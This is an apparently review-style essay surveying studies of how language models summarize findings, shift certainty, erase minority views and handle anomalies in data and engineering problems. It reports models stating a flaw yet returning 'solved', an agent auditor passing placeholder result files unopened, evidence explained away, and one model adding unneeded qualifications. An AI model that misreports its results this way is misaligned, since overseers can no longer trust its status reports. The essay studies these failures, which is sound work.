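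Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that the conditions under which a finding holds are part of the finding, and that how much a summary can omit depends on the reader's question. A researcher deciding whether to read the migraine study needs only the main result, but omitting the conditions becomes dangerous if someone later uses the same summary to write a treatment guideline. They admit that nobody has yet traced a machine-written summary from one use to the other. They also accept that without an imperfect summary, people would often read nothing.

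Lee, Lee and colleagues tested their criterion on 300 management discussions from companies' quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. Two small models judged each company's outlook as good, neutral or bad, once from the full text and once from a summary about 4% as long. With an ordinary prompt, summaries by GPT-5.4-mini changed the judgment for 31.5% of the reports and 24.9% of the calls. When the models reread the full text instead, the judgment changed for 7.0% of the reports and 5.7% of the calls.

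Caveats, comparisons and offsetting results made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing ones back, 37% of the judgments that the summaries had changed returned to the original, compared with 16 to 19% when they added the same number of other facts, so the lost context often mattered. But some models' summaries made judgments more optimistic and others made them more pessimistic. The readers were also models, so human investors might have reacted differently.

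### Conclusions broader than the source

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and DeepSeek with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summarized 100 full medical articles.

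The researchers looked for three kinds of generalization in the conclusions:

- Generic statements, which describe a whole category of people or things without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- Results in the present tense, which extend a finding beyond the sample that the researchers studied.
- Recommendations, such as advice to offer a treatment when the original only describes its effect.

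A text counted as "generalized" if its conclusions included at least one of these and as "restricted" if they included none. Across all models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts.

The table shows results for newer models on the 100 medical abstracts, of which 80 were restricted and 20 generalized. The "accuracy prompt" was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

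| Model | Broadened, simple prompt (of 80) | Narrowed, simple prompt (of 20) | Broadened, accuracy prompt (of 80) | Narrowed, accuracy prompt (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 73 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 61 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 67 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

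Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases. These are net figures; DeepSeek's 26%, for example, is 29 broadened conclusions minus three narrowed ones, out of 100 abstracts. They also understate how often a model broadened a conclusion when it could. With the accuracy prompt, LLaMA broadened 73 of the 80 abstracts with restricted conclusions, or 91%.

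Most models were clearly more likely to broaden a conclusion than to narrow one. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of the restricted conclusions and narrowed 15% of the generalized ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 18% and narrowed 15%, which shows no clear tendency either way, though only 20 abstracts had generalized conclusions that could be narrowed.

Summaries by Claude 2, 3.5 and 3.7 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalized, but they were not always faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had generalized conclusions for 40 of the medical abstracts, twice as many as the originals had.

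Asking the models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, though it seems to have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of something more after being told not to, but they did not test this. Asking the models to work step by step had no significant effect. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%.

The researchers also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they had generalized conclusions. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 20% of the experts' summaries had one, for example, that odds ratio would put the models' share at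 55%, which is less than three times as high. The comparison left out the Claude models, which had done best on abstracts.

### Does a broader conclusion mislead?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that Peters and Chin-Yee measure changes in wording without separating exaggeration from reasonable inference. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and readers often want a summary to explain what the results mean. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. They anticipate this objection and argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one that keeps the original scope of the findings.

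The study's examples include both harmless and harmful changes. One abstract reported that coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The switch to the present tense counts as an overgeneralization, but few readers would act differently because of it. Another abstract reported that certain weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with diabetes, without an effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". It left out the body mass index result, which a doctor who also hoped for weight loss would have needed.

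The coding can also miss a harmful omission. It would not flag the migraine summary that left out the older patients, because that summary gave quantities, used the past tense and recommended nothing. The study is therefore good evidence that models widen claims, but it doesn't measure how often they omit a subgroup that did not respond.

Grawitch also tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models did not reliably produce the generalizations. A test on one article is weak evidence about current models, but larger studies have since tested newer ones.

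### Newer models

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models change how certain a claim sounds. Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and rewrote them as news. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which version sounded more certain. People agreed only weakly with each other about this, but GPT-5.4-mini matched their average better than a typical person did.

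The models changed the certainty of findings in 38 to 64% of their scientific paraphrases and up to 75% of their news versions. Human journalists changed it in 24% of their versions of the same findings, though they had not been asked to preserve the meaning. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In summaries and rewrites of whole abstracts, increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, but Belem and colleagues have not checked this measure as thoroughly against human judgment.

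Models did not all shift certainty in the same direction. When the full-size GPT-5.4 rewrote findings as news, it raised certainty in 15% of cases and lowered it in about 31%. On radiology sentences, it raised certainty in 16% and lowered it in about 3%. The largest Claude model tested, Opus 4.7, changed certainty in 56% of the news versions, compared with 75% for the small Haiku 4.5, but it was no better than the mid-sized model on radiology paraphrases. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found a stronger shift toward certainty in clinical text, where three models turned roughly two in five of the uncertain diagnoses they kept into definite ones.

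Unlike in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, greedy decoding made the distortion worse. The two results may be compatible, because greedy decoding strengthens whichever wording a model already favors, broad or narrow. The prompts also had different effects, with instructions to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reducing distortion in news versions from 64% to 42%. Under those instructions, increases and decreases were about equally common.

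The newest OpenAI models can be too cautious. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9% of the claims and weakened or limited another 38%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 0.4% and 12%. Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected overstated claims, but most of the added qualifications were unnecessary. When asked only to polish the paragraphs, none of the 12 models added unsupported qualifications.

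These results show that current models have no fixed tendency to make scientific claims broader. They don't establish whether GPT-6 Astra writes faithful summaries, because revising a paragraph is a different task from summarizing it.

### Minority opinions and unusual values

In a set of survey answers, an exception may be an opinion that few people hold. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarize 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions and found that the summaries underrepresented minority views. A smaller model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary captured each person's opinion.

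Limited space could explain part of this gap. One sentence can cover a point that 200 people made, but covering 20 people's different objections may take 20 sentences. Again, whether the omission does harm depends on the reader. An official who wants to know the most popular option doesn't need the rare objections, but one looking for problems with a plan does.

Averages can hide exceptions in tables and charts in a similar way. If 999 blood pressure readings average 120 and one more is 177, the overall average is 120.06. A model could correctly report an average of 120 and no trend, but a doctor checking that summary for dangerous peaks would miss the single reading of 177.

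There is less evidence on how often models do this. *RADAR* (2025), a benchmark from Google, tests whether models notice outliers and other problems in tables without a hint, but the models have to analyze the data, not decide what belongs in a summary. The home-monitoring study by Shukla and colleagues provides more direct evidence, since its models left out most abnormalities even when the prompt flagged them.

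### Simulated respondents

Instead of surveying people, some researchers ask a model to answer as a particular person would, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio. The averages are often reasonable, but the answers vary too little. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), ranking 22 questions by their average answer gave roughly the same order for simulated people as for real people (a correlation of 0.71), but the simulated people agreed with each other more. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared models with Korean shoppers choosing instant noodles under 12 promotions. The models reproduced the main differences between promotions but not the unusually large or small purchases.

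This can make minority opinions disappear. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models consistently overestimated how common a subgroup's main opinion was, often to an extreme degree. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) included a task similar to the experiments with flashing lights. Every model chose the more frequent option every time for everyone it simulated, but only 30% of the real people did so.

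A model could produce too little variation even if it knew the population perfectly. Let Y be a person's answer and X the facts in the prompt, such as age and job. The total variance has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Survey answers vary both between groups, whose average answers differ, and among people with the same age and job. If age and job account for 10% of the variance and the model gives each simulated person the average answer for their group, the other 90% disappears. The average is the best single guess for each person, but the simulated answers together are a poor sample because they vary too little.

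This explanation fits the finding in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) that simulated people varied more when the prompt included a real person's other survey answers. It also fits a result by Meister and colleagues, cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), that models describe a group's range of opinions better than they simulate it. The participants with the sliders showed a similar gap. Preference training may contribute too, but *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cautions that nobody has shown that it caused the loss of variance in the models tested there.

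Real surveys can also lose variation if participants let a chatbot answer for them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked how drone operators should handle people's data. The chatbot answers typically covered more themes than the human ones (a median of four instead of one), but they were more alike. Requests to delete data appeared in 30% of human answers and 11% of chatbot answers.

### Regularization or a style of writing?

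Simulated respondents regularize, meaning that their answers vary less than people's. A model that turns a cautious finding into a general claim may be doing the same thing, replacing an unusual finding with a more typical one. Or it may have learned the confident style of summaries and news stories.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models pick up overgeneralization from human writing, and that raters may reward confident, widely applicable answers during post-training. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that the style is learned. In that study, people and models were asked how best to report a treatment's effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people, and often gave clarity to non-experts as the reason. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly preferred "This study suggests", as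 people did.

Belem and colleagues tested the other explanation, that models rewrite claims to fit their beliefs, by asking models how strongly they believed each scientific claim. If it were right, models should have strengthened the claims they accepted and weakened the ones they doubted, but belief was almost unrelated to the changes in certainty. Genre clearly mattered, since some models distorted certainty much more in news stories than in paraphrases. Liao and colleagues' results also fit a learned style, because the same model added qualifications for a reviewer but none when polishing.

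The evidence therefore suggests that style is the main cause of changes in certainty. It doesn't show why a summary would leave out a subgroup, because none of these studies compared surprising details with equally long, unsurprising ones.

Researchers could make that comparison with two versions of the migraine abstract, one in which the drug fails in patients over 65 and one in which it works equally well for them. Good summaries should mention the older patients more often in the first version, where they change the conclusion. If models mentioned these patients equally often in both versions, the cause would probably be a general tendency to drop subgroups. If models mentioned them less often when the drug failed, that would suggest either regularization or a bias toward good news. A third version, in which the drug fails overall but works in patients over 65, would distinguish between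 these two explanations. A model biased toward good news should mention the older patients, while one that regularizes should leave them out.

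## Do models notice anomalies in data, and do they report the ones they notice?

A model that leaves a surprising result out of its summary may have judged the result unimportant, or it may never have noticed anything surprising. Failing to notice matters most when a model analyzes the data itself. Models often do this as agents, repeatedly running a program or an experiment, reading the output and deciding what to do next. An agent has to spot the surprising result among pages of ordinary output, recognize that something is wrong and mention it in the report.

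### Evidence that agents collect but don't use

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields. Some tasks were routine, such as running a molecular simulation by a known method. Others required investigation, such as identifying the metals dissolved in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching for color changes. The models were GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and GPT-OSS-120B (2025), so the results don't describe the best current models.

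The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces (full records of runs) that Ríos-García and colleagues analyzed. They replaced a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in only 26%. Both figures are shares of traces, not of evidence, so they don't show that agents discard most of what they find.

The percentages come from a sample of 626 traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the tested models, labeled each message in a trace with a category such as hypothesis, test, evidence or judgment, then linked related messages, for example evidence to the judgment it informed. Ríos-García and colleagues searched the resulting graphs for patterns. They counted a trace as ignoring evidence if it contained a piece of evidence that no later step used.

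Every tool output counted as evidence, even a list of files, and a trace counted as ignoring evidence if the agent left one output unused. If an agent ignores 5% of its outputs and receives 20 in a run, the chance that it ignores at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. So a figure of 68% is compatible with agents that use nearly everything they find. This way of counting may also explain why the rate was higher for routine tasks (82%) than for detective work (60%), since routine tasks probably produce more output that needs no response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most successful of the three models, but it ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. It also tended to make more tool calls, which gave it more outputs to ignore.

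The labeling probably raised the figure further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to leave out a link whenever it was uncertain, and evidence counted as ignored when a link was missing. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links, but they seem to have judged only the links the model had drawn, without looking for ones it had missed. Some evidence may also have been lost before the agent could use it, because the software cut older tool outputs to 100 characters when a run grew too long for a model to process at once.

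The 26% also needs careful interpretation, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. A more relevant figure is the share of traces in which the evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised it nor proposed an alternative. That share was 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. All the figures for individual models are uncertain, though, because the appendix is inconsistent. In its table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a refuted hypothesis in 41% of traces, but the figure in its text is 4%.

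In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify an unknown molecule and requested a list of structures with the right chemical formula. The tool returned 20 candidates, including the correct one. The agent started an unrelated calculation and then guessed structures one at a time, without using the list.

In another trace, the same model suspected that a compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum of one. One signal in the simulation came from six hydrogen atoms, but the matching signal in the real spectrum came from three. The model pointed out the mismatch and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, arguing that simulations are only approximate.

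The two agents failed in different ways. The agent with the list never used the evidence, so more attention to its own output might have helped, whereas the agent with the spectrum understood the evidence and then explained it away.

### Strange results that nobody asked about

Agents working on longer projects have also overlooked anomalies that a person would find glaring. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, describe a system in which models act as scientist, coder and auditor to do research with little human input. In one case, a trained robot controller never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, yet every attempt was recorded as a normal completion, and the system did not question this. Sun and colleagues call the problem "anomaly blindness" and believe that current models have it systematically. They don't name the model involved or measure how often this happens, so the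 evidence is anecdotal.

The system also accepted robot videos in which objects floated and grippers closed on empty air. But in an appendix, Sun and colleagues trace what seem to be the same videos to a fault in the rendering software. The robot had done its task correctly, but the researchers had spent a day convinced that the experiment had failed. A faithful report would still include the strange videos, just as it would include a blood pressure of 177 from a badly fitted cuff. It should describe them before interpreting them, since the researchers themselves misinterpreted them at first.

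In another episode, more than thirty files that should have contained results held only placeholders. The auditor confirmed that the folders existed and held the right number of files, but it did not open any of them, and the system went on to draft a paper. Sun and colleagues later gave the same files to a single model of similar ability and told it only to take over the project and decide on the next step. It opened the files and found the problem immediately. This was one test on one project, but it suggests that the agents could have recognized the anomaly if they had opened the files.

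A system may notice an anomaly but explain it incorrectly. In one Agon project, a bug reversed a search program's scores, so the program kept exploring the worst option. When asked why the results were poor, the system gave a plausible explanation based on how such searches normally explore, without inspecting the scores. The poor results stayed in the record, but a reader would have attributed them to an ordinary weakness of the method.

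Planting errors makes the test more systematic, because the experimenters know exactly what there is to find. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) includes two such tests on mechanics problems. In one, models checked worked solutions that each had a single wrong step. In the other, models were asked to solve problems with missing, contradictory or physically impossible data. Only some prompts included a warning that a problem might be flawed.

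| Model | Planted errors found when checking a solution (of 21) | Flawed problems rejected without a warning (of 20) | Flawed problems rejected with a warning (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 16 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 8 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 | 6 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 3 | 17 |

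Claude Sonnet 5 found every planted error when its task was to look for one, but without a warning it rejected only a quarter of the flawed problems. A wrong step in a solution may be easier to find than a flaw in the problem, so these columns aren't directly comparable. The effect of the warning is clearer because the problems were the same with and without it. Models evidently catch far more anomalies when warned that there may be some.

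However, a model can notice a flaw without rejecting the problem. When given no warning, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 together failed to reject 23 of these simpler flawed problems. In 11 of the 23 replies, they stated the flaw and answered anyway.

Anomalies in real data are usually much rarer than in such tests, and rarity might change how models respond. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, had three small open models repeatedly call a software tool that failed at rates from 20% down to 0.01%. Mao hypothesized that the models would give longer explanations as failures became rarer and more surprising, until failures were so rare that the models treated them as noise. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest at a 5% failure rate, averaging 28.4 words. At the three lowest rates, they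 averaged 17 to 19 words.

This is very weak evidence that models pay less attention to rare events. The tool never failed in 90 of the 240 combinations of model, failure rate and other conditions. This is expected at such low rates, since a tool that fails once in 10,000 calls has less than a 10% chance of failing in a run of 1,000. Mao then made sure that failures occurred in a follow-up run, which produced 72 usable cells across three models, three failure rates and several ways of asking for an explanation, so most comparisons rest on a couple of runs. The study also measured the models' stated confidence and the length of their explanations, not whether they detected the failure, and a short explanation can still be a good report.

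### False alarms

On TelecomTS, a data set of measurements from a telecommunications network, models made the opposite error and flagged normal fluctuations as anomalous. A model with a general bias toward the expected pattern should instead dismiss real anomalies as fluctuations. Both errors could come from not knowing how much variation is normal for the data.

It can be hard to tell which values deserve attention. Sun and colleagues say their system overlooks anomalies such as a point three standard deviations from the average. But if 10,000 readings follow a normal distribution, about 27 will be at least that far from the average by chance. An analyst who investigated all 27 would waste a lot of time, so a report on anomalies has to be selective.

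False alarms also make true alarms less useful. Suppose that one reading in 1,000 is a real anomaly and that a model flags 99% of real anomalies and 1% of normal readings. Among 1,000 readings, it will flag the real anomaly and about ten normal ones, so only 9% of its flags will be right. People who have to check every flag may soon stop checking. The auditor in Agon rated the problems it found as critical in 104 of its 105 reports, and the one milder report passed the empty files.

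Warnings can cause false alarms too. In Yang and Wang's test with the simpler problems, the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected none of the 20 valid problems when it received no warning, but eight when it received one. Most models raised no more than two false alarms with the warning. A warning to look for anomalies can therefore work well, but we need to test it on data that contain none.

### A beam that lifts off the ground

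Yang and Wang's main experiment separates noticing an anomaly from reporting it. They wrote 30 pairs of difficult mechanics problems. The two problems in each pair differed only in one value or assumption, which made one valid and the other impossible. Two independent methods had to agree on each answer to within one part in a million, and for three of the five types of problem, a third program confirmed the flaw. The 14 models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Nothing in the prompt suggested that a problem might be flawed.

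One pair concerns a steel beam 7.8 meters long that rests on a bed of soil. The bed pushes up on the beam wherever the beam presses into it, but it can't pull the beam down. If w is how far a point on the beam has sunk, the bed's force per meter of beam is

r = k · w if w > 0, and r = 0 otherwise

With the values in the problem, k is about 30 kilonewtons per meter for each millimeter of sinking. Measured from the left end, a load of 130 kilonewtons presses down at 3.7 meters and one of 510 kilonewtons at 6.2 meters.

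The heavy load near the right end tips the beam. Together, the two loads act like a single load 5.7 meters from the left end. If the beam were perfectly stiff, the far end would lift whenever the combined load was outside the middle third, which here runs from 2.6 to 5.2 meters. A real beam also bends, and with bending included, the leftmost 2.15 meters are calculated to come off the bed and the end to rise by 3.49 millimeters.

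The problem also gives a dial gauge reading for the left end of the beam. In the valid version, the gauge shows that the end has risen by 3.49 millimeters. In the impossible version, it shows that the end has sunk by 2.84 millimeters. The bed would then have to push up on that end with about 86 kilonewtons per meter, but according to all the other data, the beam isn't touching the bed there.

Four models handled the impossible version in four different ways:

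- GPT-6 Astra calculated that the end should rise by about 3.49 millimeters, pointed out that the gauge contradicted this, and returned "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 also noted that the gauge was inconsistent with the rest of the problem. It ignored the reading, gave the answers for a beam that lifts off, and returned "solved".
- Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the reading "directly confirms the left end remains in contact". It gave answers for a beam that touches the bed along its whole length and returned "solved".
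- Claude Haiku 4.5 took the reading as the true position of the end, built its answer on it and returned "solved".

The anomaly here is the conflict between the gauge and the other data, not the reading itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the odd reading exactly as the problem gave it, but missed the conflict. Claude Sonnet 5 considered whether the end was touching the bed, which should have exposed the conflict, but relied on the gauge for the answer. A test that checked only whether the models had kept the 2.84 would have rated both replies above Claude Fable 5.1's.

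### Noticing a flaw and still returning "solved"

The table shows how nine of the 14 models did on all 30 pairs. A false alarm is a valid problem that the model rejected.

| Model | Valid problems solved | Impossible problems rejected | Impossible problems not rejected, but flaw stated | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 30 | none left | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | none left | 0 |
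| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 22 | 2 of 8 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 8 of 23 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 2 of 27 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 of 20 | 14 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, also rejected all 30 impossible problems and solved all 30 valid ones. So current models can notice such contradictions and report them without being warned about them. But GPT-6 Astra missed four of the simpler flawed problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 missed two.

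A model that can solve a problem may still fail to reject its impossible version. GPT-5.5 solved 18 of the valid problems and rejected 28 of the impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 25 and rejected 7. A model may also reject a problem without noticing anything wrong with it. The only reason gpt-oss-120b gave for rejecting any problem, valid or impossible, was the difficulty of calculating by hand.

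Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw but had the status "solved". In 11, the model answered a corrected version of the problem. Eight of those replies solved the problem of the beam that lifts off without using the gauge reading. In two others, the stated load was more than another beam could carry, and the model used the largest load it could carry instead. In one, the problem described a disk's fit on its shaft as tight even though a spin test had loosened it, and the model treated the fit as loose. In the remaining reply, Claude Opus 5 used a load that the beam could never have carried, so its answer matches no possible state of the beam.

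Two models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, classified the replies without knowing which model had written them, and no human expert checked their labels. But Yang and Wang also compared the numbers in the replies with the solutions of the corrected problems, and the two matched in all 11 cases. The narrow range of problems is a bigger limitation, since eight of the 12 replies came from the beam on the soil bed. A suspicious gauge is unusually easy to set aside, because the other values still make a complete problem. On the simpler problems, the same three models stated the flaw in only about half of the cases they failed to reject.

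A reader who sees only the word "solved" can't distinguish between three kinds of failure. Sometimes the model never notices the anomaly, as in the 21 of 30 replies where Claude Haiku 4.5 neither checked nor mentioned the flaw. Sometimes it makes the right check but explains the result away, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in 14 of 30 replies. And sometimes it notices the anomaly and describes it correctly, but leaves it out of the status. Asking about the anomaly afterward would probably help most with this last failure, just as people could still estimate proportions they had not reproduced.

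The corrections resemble the case of the clerk who types 71 instead of 17. If the gauge is faulty, the solution for the lifted beam is the best estimate of what happened. But the gauge may be right and another value wrong. If the heavy load actually stood closer to the middle, for example, the left end might well have sunk. An engineer at the site could check the load's position, but only after learning that the data conflict.

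Whether the 11 corrections count as regularization depends on who reads the reply. They made the problem more consistent, and the models had clearly understood the data they set aside. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction and could object to it, but software that read only the status would treat the problem as solved. Such software could also check the reply's field for a reason, but only six of the 11 corrections appeared there, and the other five were only in the prose.

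The form partly explains this. It required a reason only when the status was "cannot solve", and in that case the answer had to be left blank. A model that had found a sensible answer to a corrected problem therefore had to either withhold the answer or return "solved". Lee and colleagues similarly asked for the "document text only", which left models nowhere to note a change.

Rejection rates can also vary a lot between runs of the same model. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in another run a day or so later. The prompts were the same, and it still solved 28 of the valid problems. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its results normally vary this much. They did not classify the new replies, so we don't know whether the model stated the flaw in the 18 problems it failed to reject.

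### Offering a "flawed" status

Yang and Wang then replaced the form's "cannot solve" option with the status "flawed", and added a list of possible defects and a request for one sentence naming the flaw. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, with no instruction to check the problem. They tested both forms on four Claude models over the same period.

| Model | Pairs | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
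|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new form greatly increased rejections. Claude Opus 5 may have noticed the flaws all along and only lacked a suitable way to report them, since its earlier replies had stated every flaw that it failed to reject. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 problems with the new form, but in the first experiment it had stated the flaw in only eight of the 23 problems it failed to reject, so a better way to report flaws can't be the whole explanation for its change. A list of defects such as "contradictory data" indicates that problems may be flawed, so the form probably made the models check more as well as report more.

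In an earlier, smaller test, Yang and Wang kept the original statuses and told five Claude models to check for flaws. The models rejected 43 of 45 impossible problems, compared with 18 with neither the instruction nor a new status. They also rejected 43 when given the form with the new status but no instruction. Yang and Wang had collected the baseline results a day and a half earlier, so some of the improvement could be ordinary variation between runs. Still, the results suggest that simply asking models to check can work about as well as adding a new status.

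The new form seems to have made models worse at solving valid problems, since three of the four solved fewer of them. Wrongly rejecting valid problems explains only part of the drop. Claude Opus 4.8 solved five fewer but rejected only two, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer without rejecting any. Some of the drop may be chance, since even strong models don't always solve the same problems from one run to the next. GPT-6 Sol solved 23 of 25 other problems in its first run, but solved only 16 of them in all three runs.

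Whether the new form is worth the false alarms depends on how common flawed problems are. Half of the problems in this experiment were impossible, which favors a form that encourages rejection. Suppose instead that one problem in 100 is flawed and that Claude Opus 4.8 rejects it, along with two in every 30 valid problems. It would then reject about eight problems in 100, only one of which would be flawed. This estimate is rough because it rests on two false alarms. Claude Opus 5 had none with the new form, so the change looks like a clear improvement for that model.

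Neither form let a model both give a usable answer and reject the original problem. An engineer would probably want the solution for a beam that lifts off the bed, along with a warning about the conflicting gauge reading. Yang and Wang did not test a status such as "solved after a correction", which would show how many models choose "solved" only because no other status lets them give an answer.

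## What happens to exceptions when data pass through several models?

A model's report often becomes another model's data. One agent might summarize a machine's log, another might write a weekly report from that summary, and a third might answer an engineer's questions from that report. If the summary leaves out an odd reading, the later agents can't put it back, and each of them may leave out something else.

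Psychologists and linguists study such chains as iterated learning, in which each learner learns from data that the previous learner produced. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, modeled learners who all start with the same prior probability P(h) for every hypothesis h. After seeing data d, each learner uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior probability P(h | d), adopts one hypothesis at random with these probabilities, and generates new data from it. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner adopts a hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data started the chain.

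### Why the chain returns to the prior

Take a chain of inspectors who expect 10% of machines to be faulty. Each reads a one-word report from the previous inspector, "faulty" or "normal", forms a belief and writes a one-word report in turn. They write the wrong word 5% of the time, and they all know this. For an inspector who reads "faulty", the probability that the machine is faulty is

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

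so an inspector who samples from the posterior believes the report 68% of the time.

If the first inspector examines a faulty machine, the second inspector will believe that it is faulty with a probability of 64%, the fourth with 30%, the sixth with 17% and the eleventh with just under 11%. If the machine is normal, the probability that an inspector believes it is faulty rises from zero toward the same 10%, so the eleventh inspector's belief hardly depends on the machine's actual condition.

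This would not show up in the overall numbers. If 100 of 1,000 machines were faulty, the eleventh inspectors would still call about 100 faulty, but only about 11 of those would actually be faulty.

The proof has two parts. Suppose that, across many chains, the learners' beliefs already follow the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the next learner adopts h is then

Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h)

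where the sums run over all possible data d. The last step works because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. So a chain that has reached the prior stays there.

Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain converges to the prior by pointing out that it is a form of Gibbs sampling, a method for sampling two unknowns together when they can only be drawn one at a time. The method draws the first unknown given the current value of the second, then the second given the new value of the first, and repeats. The pairs eventually follow the joint distribution. A chain of learners does the same with hypotheses and data, because each learner draws a hypothesis given the data and then draws new data given that hypothesis. The pairs therefore end up following P(d | h) · P(h), in which the hypotheses follow the prior. The remaining distance from the prior shrinks by a roughly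 constant factor at each step, which in the example is a reduction of about 39% per inspector.

The theorem requires that a chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. If the inspectors never wrote the wrong word, each report of "faulty" would lead the next inspector to believe there was a fault and write "faulty" again. Griffiths and Kalish call a state that the chain can enter but never leave a sink. Inspectors who made no copying errors would therefore keep every exception forever, whatever they expected. The theorem also assumes that each learner sees only what the previous one produced. An inspector who can look at the machine has evidence that doesn't weaken along the chain.

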